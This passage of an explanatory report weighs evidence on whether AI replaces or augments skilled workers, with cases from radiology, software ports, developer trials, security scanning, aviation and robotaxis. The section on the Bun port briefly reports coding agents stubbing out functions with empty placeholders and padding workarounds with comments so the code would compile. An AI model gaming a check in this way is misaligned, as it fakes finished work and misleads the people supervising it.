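The evidence therefore supports the weaker answer, that AI did not reduce demand for radiologists, which was growing for other reasons. Hinton was wrong about how soon hospitals could do without radiologists. But radiology is so far a poor test of the theory that cheaper work attracts enough new customers to create jobs, because AI has not yet made most image reading much cheaper.

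### Radiologists who see the AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that Autor and Manyika describe, in which an accurate AI did not improve radiologists' work on average.

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Both the AI and the radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, and the researchers compared these estimates with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how each one used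 the AI's predictions.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their answers moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists'. They also took 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4 per cent. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and a statistical combination of their unaided answers and the AI's was more accurate than either alone.

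Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists changed their minds with an equation in log odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

log odds with the AI = d × (log odds without the AI) + b × (evidence from the AI)

For a perfect reasoner, d and b would both equal 1. The radiologists' d was 0.88 and their b was 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. This mistake alone could not have made them less accurate, because they would still have moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

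The harm came from double counting, as in Amin and colleagues' model, because the radiologist's and the AI's estimates were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 50 per cent, while the AI's estimate is 30 per cent. Since the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist should probably lower theirs. But 30 per cent is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who ignores the overlap counts the AI's prediction as further evidence of disease. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist's probability rises to 59 per cent.

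This matches the experiment's results. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain. The two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should decide it. When the prediction is confident, the AI alone does better than a radiologist who can see the prediction, because the radiologist gives it too little weight. When the prediction is uncertain, a radiologist does better without seeing it. Most cases should therefore go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

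How many cases go to the AI and how many to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. The system then makes fewer costly errors than radiologists alone and uses about half as much of their time. This is synergy across the whole caseload, although radiologists and the AI rarely work on the same case.

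Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since urged radiology departments to adopt this kind of division of labour, in a commentary described in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. This may be difficult in practice, because the calculation treats one abnormality at a time, but an X-ray may show several. A radiologist might have to open an image for one of them even if the AI had ruled out another. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and the radiologists had only brief training with it. With more practice they might learn to allow for the overlap, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should then go to radiologists using AI.

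### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening provides much better evidence that AI can replace radiologists' work. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

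Using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader cut screen-reading work by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The saving came almost entirely from dropping the second reader for women with AI risk scores below 10. If one woman in ten scores 10 and still gets two readings, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45 per cent. The saving can't exceed 50 per cent as long as a person reads every mammogram. The method would save no readings in countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States.

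The researchers had to check that less human reading did not lead to more missed cancers, so they counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
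|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women and met its aim of ruling out a rise of 20 per cent or more in interval cancers. The 12 per cent fall could be due to chance, since the true effect might be anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial is good evidence that using AI with fewer readings is about as safe as using two radiologists, but it doesn't establish that doing so prevents interval cancers.

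The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, in which case finding them earlier was probably a benefit. Others might never have caused harm.

The trial didn't measure employment, and Sweden is short of breast radiologists, so hospitals may use the saved hours to clear other work. But we wouldn't expect faster reading to create much extra demand for screening, because the number of mammograms depends mainly on how many women the programme invites. Unless Sweden widens the age range or invites women more often, screening will need fewer hours from radiologists. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI this way.

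### Reading without a radiologist

To save more than half of the readings, the AI would have to report some images without any radiologist. European rules have allowed this for some chest X-rays since 2022, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. That year, the company Oxipit obtained clearance for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays by itself. European rules therefore don't fully explain why radiologists still read these X-rays.

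On 2 September 2026, Vara, a company in Berlin, obtained European certification for an AI that can report a screening mammogram as normal with no human reader. At least one radiologist must read every mammogram that the AI does not classify as clearly normal. About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, so the AI could greatly reduce the number of readings. If it cleared 50 of every 100 mammograms by itself, one radiologist read each of another 40, and two read each of the remaining 10, the programme would need 60 readings. That is 70 per cent fewer than the 200 needed when two radiologists read every mammogram.

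The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Vara meets this requirement with a second system that monitors each screening site for changes in equipment, cancer detection and the share of women called back for more tests. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram from that site. Under this arrangement, people oversee the AI's overall performance instead of checking each answer. This takes less labour, but radiologists must be ready to take back the full workload at short notice, which would be difficult for a clinic that had cut its staff to match the reduced workload.

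Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reading immediately, and most existing evidence concerns AI that works with radiologists. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) cites a study of 461,818 German women in which screening with Vara's AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. Radiologists were still responsible for reading those mammograms, so the study did not test autonomous reading.

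Aidoc has developed First Read, an AI that drafts complete reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. It was still investigational in the United States at the end of November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Even if the FDA approved such a tool, a hospital that used it without a physician's final reading could not bill Medicare or Medicaid for the scan under current rules.

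## Software: AI writes the code and people direct and check it

Medicare's payment rules keep a physician involved in reading scans, but no comparable rule requires a person to read the code of most software before its release. Companies can therefore give AI as much of the programming as they trust it to do. AI agents now write code, run it and fix it based on the results. Programmers who use them spend less time writing code and more time deciding what a program should do, directing the agents, checking their work and choosing what to release.

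Some of the most detailed accounts of this way of working come from ports, which translate a program into another programming language without changing its behaviour.

### How one engineer supervised the Bun port

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so caused crashes and memory leaks. The language Rust automates much of this cleanup and rejects many of the mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has a conflict of interest.

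Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. The agents tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust for each file, and two others checked it for errors.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, agents sharing the same files disrupted one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, he asked them to make the code compile, meaning that Rust would accept it as valid. They replaced some troublesome functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem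 stopped within a few hours.

The main safeguard was Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks of Bun's behaviour and work whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner accepted the port once he had confirmed that the tests were really running and every one had passed. He also compared much of the new code with the old by eye, but the port added a million lines, too many for one person to read closely in that time.

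The tests missed some errors. Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and failed after it), and the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released versions, so the feature worked in testing but failed for users. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

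### What the supervisor has to know

Sumner had written the first version of Bun alone, including a port he did by hand. That experience led him to port everything at once instead of piece by piece. He also knew that code can compile without being finished. Willison (2026) quotes an engineer who used similar judgment to move about 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. The engineer decided what to port, in what order, and how the Rust code should look, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

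Supervisors may not need to know the new language well. Danjou, who says he can't write Rust, has used it to replace a Python tool one command at a time. Knowing what the program should do and how to test it can partly make up for not knowing the language. But Bun's regressions show the limits of this, because someone who doesn't know Rust would struggle to spot a line that looks right but behaves differently.

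Many older business systems have neither good tests nor anyone who remembers how they work. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise systems of several million lines in months. Bun, by contrast, has about half a million lines, and its author and a million checks were available. A bank whose original programmers have retired would first need someone to find out what its system does.

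### How much labour the ports saved

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, ported the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot, to Rust. Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub led the work. The GitHub figures below come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* by Engineer's Codex (2026) and *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* by InfoQ (2026).

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
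|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time, with releases continuing |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Lead engineer's time | Most of the 11 days | About three weeks |
| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

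GitHub advertised its port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. The three-week figure excludes their time, so nobody can work out the total saving from these figures.

Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, reading them would take one person about 67 forty-hour weeks. A company that had people read every line closely would lose much of the time the agents had saved.

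The estimates also compare the ports with projects that would probably never have happened. Sumner writes that without AI the team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". In each case, AI therefore added a project and didn't take a year's work away from engineers. Engineer's Codex lists other companies that have recently rewritten large programs, including Shopify and X.

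But more projects need not mean more engineers. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, porting Bun by hand would have cost $750,000 by Sumner's estimate, while porting it with AI cost $165,000 for the model and about $7,500 for 11 days of one engineer's time. The price fell by about three-quarters, but the engineering time fell a hundredfold. To keep the same number of engineers busy, companies would have to order a hundred times as many ports, and demand would need an elasticity of about 3 for that to happen. The threshold of 1 in Bessen's model applies when labour is the only cost. Here most of the remaining cost is the AI, so the price falls much less than the labour does.

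This calculation exaggerates the saving, because it relies on Sumner's guess about the alternative and leaves out the work of fixing regressions and cleaning up the code afterwards. Ports are also unusually easy to automate, since the old program shows what the new one should do.

### Trials of everyday programming

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested more ordinary work in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them faster.

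That result is now dated. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant finds it plausible for the tasks studied and the models of the time, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7, but warns against applying it more widely. The gap between what the developers believed and what the study measured still matters, because many companies rely on what their programmers tell them about AI.

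METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

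Both newer estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

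Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and does nothing for the rest, so it saves 25 per cent of the total time. If developers hold back from the trial 25 of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial measures a saving of only 17 per cent. Developers have reason to hold back more tasks as AI becomes more useful.

Time has also become harder to measure, because a developer can work on something else while an agent is running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, therefore warns against quoting the 18 per cent as a finding. METR's overall estimate was a speedup of about 6 per cent. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates about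 20 per cent, but its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. None of these figures covers the agents of late 2026.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

People who use a coding agent must spend time reviewing its proposals, including the ones they reject. The maintainers of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, asked an agent for 878 sets of changes over ten months. According to Microsoft, they accepted 67.9 per cent of the agent's proposals, compared with 82.7 per cent of all proposals to the project.

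The shortage of reviewers is easiest to see in security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of those in open-source software.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
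| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". To get around it, it has sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at their request, which leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a less favourable count. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The 217 understates the number of repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it covers only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix.

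The same problem affects the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes between September and November. But Anthropic's own count of fixed flaws rose by 208, from the September figure of 421 given in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers received about 13 new reports for every new fix, so the backlog is growing quickly. Some of these reports were only weeks old, so part of the gap should close.

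The maintainers spend much of their time on reports that lead to no important repair. By early November, the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. It judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that the other six were minor. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly rather than privately, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

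This pattern resembles the law of stretched systems, since people used a better tool for finding flaws to look for many more of them. The extra searching has increased the need for skilled reviewers, but only some of the reviewing is paid. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to check findings, while open-source maintainers are often volunteers who earn nothing for handling more reports.

### Whether AI can write the fixes

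AI can also write patches, which seems to help most when a company is fixing its own code. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that customers used an earlier Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In roughly the first six weeks of Glasswing, open-source maintainers patched only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers and the need to coordinate with them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

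In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complicated security flaws. Few of the patches closed every route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers conclude that engineers who know the code still have to oversee the work. They chose difficult flaws and the models are no longer the newest, so today's AI probably does better on routine repairs.

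AI-written fixes are therefore easing the bottleneck in companies that control their own releases and have staff to check the fixes. In volunteer projects, an AI-written patch saves the maintainer from writing one, but the maintainer still has to review it. Better patches would need less review. If maintainers could trust patches without checking them, they would no longer be a bottleneck, but they would also no longer be needed for this task.

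### Beginners and experienced programmers

If companies need people mainly to direct and check AI, they might hire fewer beginners. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this effect in records from the American payroll company ADP. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in those jobs grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. Brynjolfsson later put the fall for young workers in exposed jobs at about 11 per cent by June 2026, which suggests that the decline has continued.

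The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, and still found a relative fall of 13 per cent among young workers. The pattern also held when they left out technology firms. But a firm short of money may stop hiring beginners first, and more so in some occupations than in others. The decline also began around the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do little of a programmer's job, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the fall than of its beginning.

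The evidence that AI has raised demand for experienced programmers is weaker. Employment of older workers also grew in jobs less exposed to AI, so its growth in exposed jobs may have nothing to do with AI. The payroll study also found little difference in pay trends between exposed and other jobs. If employers were competing hard for people who can supervise AI, we would expect those people's pay to rise faster than other workers' pay.

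Most likely, demand for beginners has fallen, and the work left to experienced programmers requires more judgment but has not yet clearly raised their pay or created many more jobs. Agents now do the small bug fixes and simple changes that beginners used to learn from, so a shortage of experienced programmers could still raise their pay later.

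## Where better automation has reduced the need for people

In chess and in airliner cockpits, machines improved until one skilled person's contribution no longer made a measurable difference, and that person left the team. Driverless taxis seem to be heading the same way, though they still depend on people outside the car. It is too early to say whether AI will reduce the number of experienced programmers.

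### Chess teams

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, engines were meant to calculate tactics and check moves, while people contributed strategy and long-term plans. This worked for a time. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and engines beat both the best people and the best engines playing alone.

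The people on a winning freestyle chess team did not have to be great players. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that three grandmasters, with computers and human helpers, knocked out opponents that relied mainly on computers, but that the winner was ZackS, a team of two American amateurs. Kasparov later argued that coordinating several engines well could make up for weaker chess skills.

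The evidence on when this advantage ended is much thinner. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, written after Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero appeared in 2017, still called the human-computer team the strongest player on the planet, but cited no match as evidence. In February 2024, Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* said that engines had for years been too strong for human help to make sense. The advantage therefore ended between 2008 and 2024, probably well before 2024.

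Results from correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and take days over a move, can't establish when humans stopped adding anything to the engines' play. Engines can now defend almost any sound position, so most top games are draws, and a draw doesn't show whether the human helped.

ZackS won its tournament through skill at choosing which engine to follow in a given position. That choice matters again because engines now work on different principles, but Marginal Revolution reports that a program now makes it. Shoresh's experiment paired an engine with a much weaker program that imitates human players, and found a high potential for synergy in principle. A human style of play may therefore still help, but software may be better than a person at judging when to use it.

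### The flight engineer

Large airliners used to carry a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Jets designed for two pilots entered American service in the mid-1960s. The Boeing 737 followed a few years later but at first flew with a cockpit crew of three, partly because the Air Line Pilots Association wanted the extra eyes and hands, as the union recounts in *Aviation's Safeguard*.

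In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, to fly with two pilots. The pilots' union objected, and President Reagan appointed a task force as part of a deal that averted a strike, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981). *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely, and potentially the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310 too. The 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982, and a two-pilot version of the much larger 747 followed in 1989.

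The DC-9-80 had two computers, each able to run the autopilot and automatic throttle by itself. This system did not replace a flight engineer, because earlier DC-9s had also flown with just two pilots. On the 757 and 767, however, computers operated the aircraft's systems, monitored them and reported faults. That had been the flight engineer's main work, and Boeing argued that the computers would do it more reliably.

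The task force compared accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

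Only the first difference was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on 747s explained most of it. McLucas and colleagues therefore called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable". This doesn't prove the records were equal, since only 74 of the accidents were crew-related and the two groups flew different aircraft.

Some evidence favoured keeping the flight engineer. In voluntary reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. When three-person crews spotted another aircraft in time to avoid it, the engineer saw it first in 37 per cent of cases. Engineers did catch things, but not enough to make a visible difference to the accident record. Airliner accidents have since become much rarer with two pilots in the cockpit, and the union now accepts that two-person crews proved safe.

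Automation has not yet reduced crews on large passenger aircraft below two pilots, which is still the minimum under international rules, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*. The Flight Safety Foundation describes NASA research on what pilots contribute, which could eventually help designers automate enough of the work for one pilot to fly the aircraft. That would be a bigger step than removing the flight engineer, because nobody could take over if the pilot fell ill.

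### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants answer requests for information that cars send in confusing situations, usually within seconds, but do not drive the cars. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo says its cars resolve most of these requests before the answer arrives.

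The ratio is based on people on duty, not people employed. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes 11,760 hours a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, so there are about ten cars per employee. The saving is still large. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, which would take 200,000 hours at an assumed 20 miles an hour, so each hour of remote assistance covers about 17 hours of driving.

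But taxi drivers do more than drive, and *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) traces where each part of their work goes.

| Work | Ordinary taxi | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Car |
| Cleaning and refuelling | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with accidents | Driver | Field support agent |
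| Monitoring and helping from a distance | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, who also looks after the sensors |

In its letter, Waymo also lists electricians, security guards, depot managers and the professional drivers who test the technology, and calls the remote assistants a "relatively small portion" of the staff. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) describes a depot employee's unpleasant work cleaning the cars. Some of the work also falls on public employees. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi's door to check on a sleeping passenger.

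Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, estimate that a shift from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent, while the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. The estimate comes from a model based on observation and 27 interviews, not a count of jobs lost, and is sensitive to how many cars each worker can support.

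If those figures describe the same number of rides, ridership would have to grow between 2.3 and 4.2 times to keep as many people employed. If fares halved, that growth would require an elasticity of demand between about 1.2 and 2.1. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, expects cheaper trips to expand the sector. But Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites the International Energy Agency's finding that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in America and China. A drivers' union in Atlanta nevertheless says Waymo is already pushing down its members' pay, according to Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*. The union has an interest in saying so, though more competition for passengers could have that effect.

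Remote staff can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that keeping a person involved does not always make the system safer.

### Hurricane forecasts

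Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center still decide the official forecast, although an AI model now predicts storms' paths more accurately than they do. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that Google DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead, in figures up to 6 September. The model also led in 2025.

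Google DeepMind (2026) developed the model with the center's forecasters and others, and reports that its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its lead is smaller on storm strength, where it only matched the official forecast. The best strength forecasts came from a program that combines several models and corrects their biases, so software is taking over the choice between models here too.

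Lowry defends the forecasters as more consistent than the models. A model's predicted path can swing back and forth every six or 12 hours, while forecasters adjust theirs gradually. Officials planning an evacuation need a fairly steady forecast, and the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to provide one. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error but jumped around far more than the official forecast. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

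The need for consistent forecasts is a weak reason to expect people to keep forecasting storm tracks, because a program could also smooth its forecasts, for instance by averaging the last few. Deciding how much accuracy to give up for consistency is harder to automate, because it means weighing the cost of an unnecessary evacuation against the risk of a late one. Forecasters may therefore spend less time predicting the track and more time advising the people who act on the forecast.

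### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

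The proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. No mathematician had to read every line. People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement, but that is a far smaller job than checking the proof themselves.

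Alpöge's account suggests that the human contribution mattered early on but less later. It doesn't show whether Claude could have found the proof without guidance, so the case is evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. The proof is strong evidence that checking no longer needs an expert reader, but weak evidence about whether choosing an approach still needs an expert.

### Conditions for substitution

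These cases suggest that five conditions make automation more likely to replace people: the outcome is easy to check, the system can stop safely, the setting is bounded, people can't spot the machine's remaining errors, and demand doesn't grow as costs fall.

| Case | Cheap to check? | Safe to stop? | Bounded setting? | Do people still improve the result? | Does demand grow as costs fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
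| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Hardly relevant |
| Flight engineer | No, takes years of accident records | No, but two pilots remain | Partly | Not measurably | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | Partly | Usually | Approved areas | Sometimes | Unknown |
| Hurricane tracks | Yes, within days | No | Mostly | Consistency, not average accuracy | Probably not |
| Riemann proof | Yes, by computer | Yes | Yes | Early on, perhaps | Unknown |

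The flight engineer's job disappeared even though three of the five conditions weren't met. Checking the effect on safety required years of accident records, but these already existed for earlier two-pilot jets. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but the pilots were still there to handle whatever the automation could not. A safe way to stop seems to matter mainly when a company removes the last person who could take over. Waymo's cars therefore have to be able to pull over by themselves if they lose contact with remote staff. The Swedish breast-screening trial could more easily drop the second reader for most mammograms because one radiologist still read every image.

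Air travel also grew enormously, but that growth created no work for flight engineers on aircraft designed to fly without them. Growing demand could still protect some jobs in robotaxi services, because each ride takes some human time.

*Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out that driverless transport is not new, and lists lifts without attendants, automated metro lines and a fifty-year-old people mover in Morgantown. These run in shafts or on tracks, which rule out most surprises, and they can usually stop safely. Robotaxis show that engineers can also automate vehicles in less restricted settings, since these cars drive among cyclists and roadworks.

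If people can't spot a machine's errors, that is a good reason to remove the people only if the machine is safe enough on its own. Each check is worth less as the machine becomes more accurate, so an employer may reasonably stop paying for checks. But if the machine still makes dangerous mistakes that nobody can spot, removing the checkers saves wages without reducing the danger. When checking results is cheap, an organisation can measure whether its people improve them, which helps it tell these situations apart.

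Machines do well in all of these cases, so the examples can't show that the conditions are sufficient for substitution. Reading normal chest X-rays may be a counterexample. The task is narrow, the software can pass doubtful images to a radiologist, and European rules allow it to report some X-rays alone, yet radiologists still read them. Perhaps this is because a missed disease may not come to light for months, but that explanation was made after the fact, so it doesn't test the conditions. A prediction would be a better test, for example that weather services will automate track forecasts before they automate evacuation advice.

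### Whether the skilled work has only moved

Some of the work in these cases moved to people who design, maintain and remotely assist the machines, so someone could argue that the need for skilled people didn't really fall. The 1981 task force advised the FAA to hire more experts in cockpit software. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote assistants. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, found that automating taxis regroups tasks across the whole service, not just the driver's.

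The title of the 2023 taxi study raises the question of whether the work was shifting rather than shrinking, and the 2024 model suggests that it would do both. Higher pay for the remaining workers supports the claim that automation can make skill more valuable, but the loss of more than half the frontline jobs counts against the claim that it increases the number of people needed.

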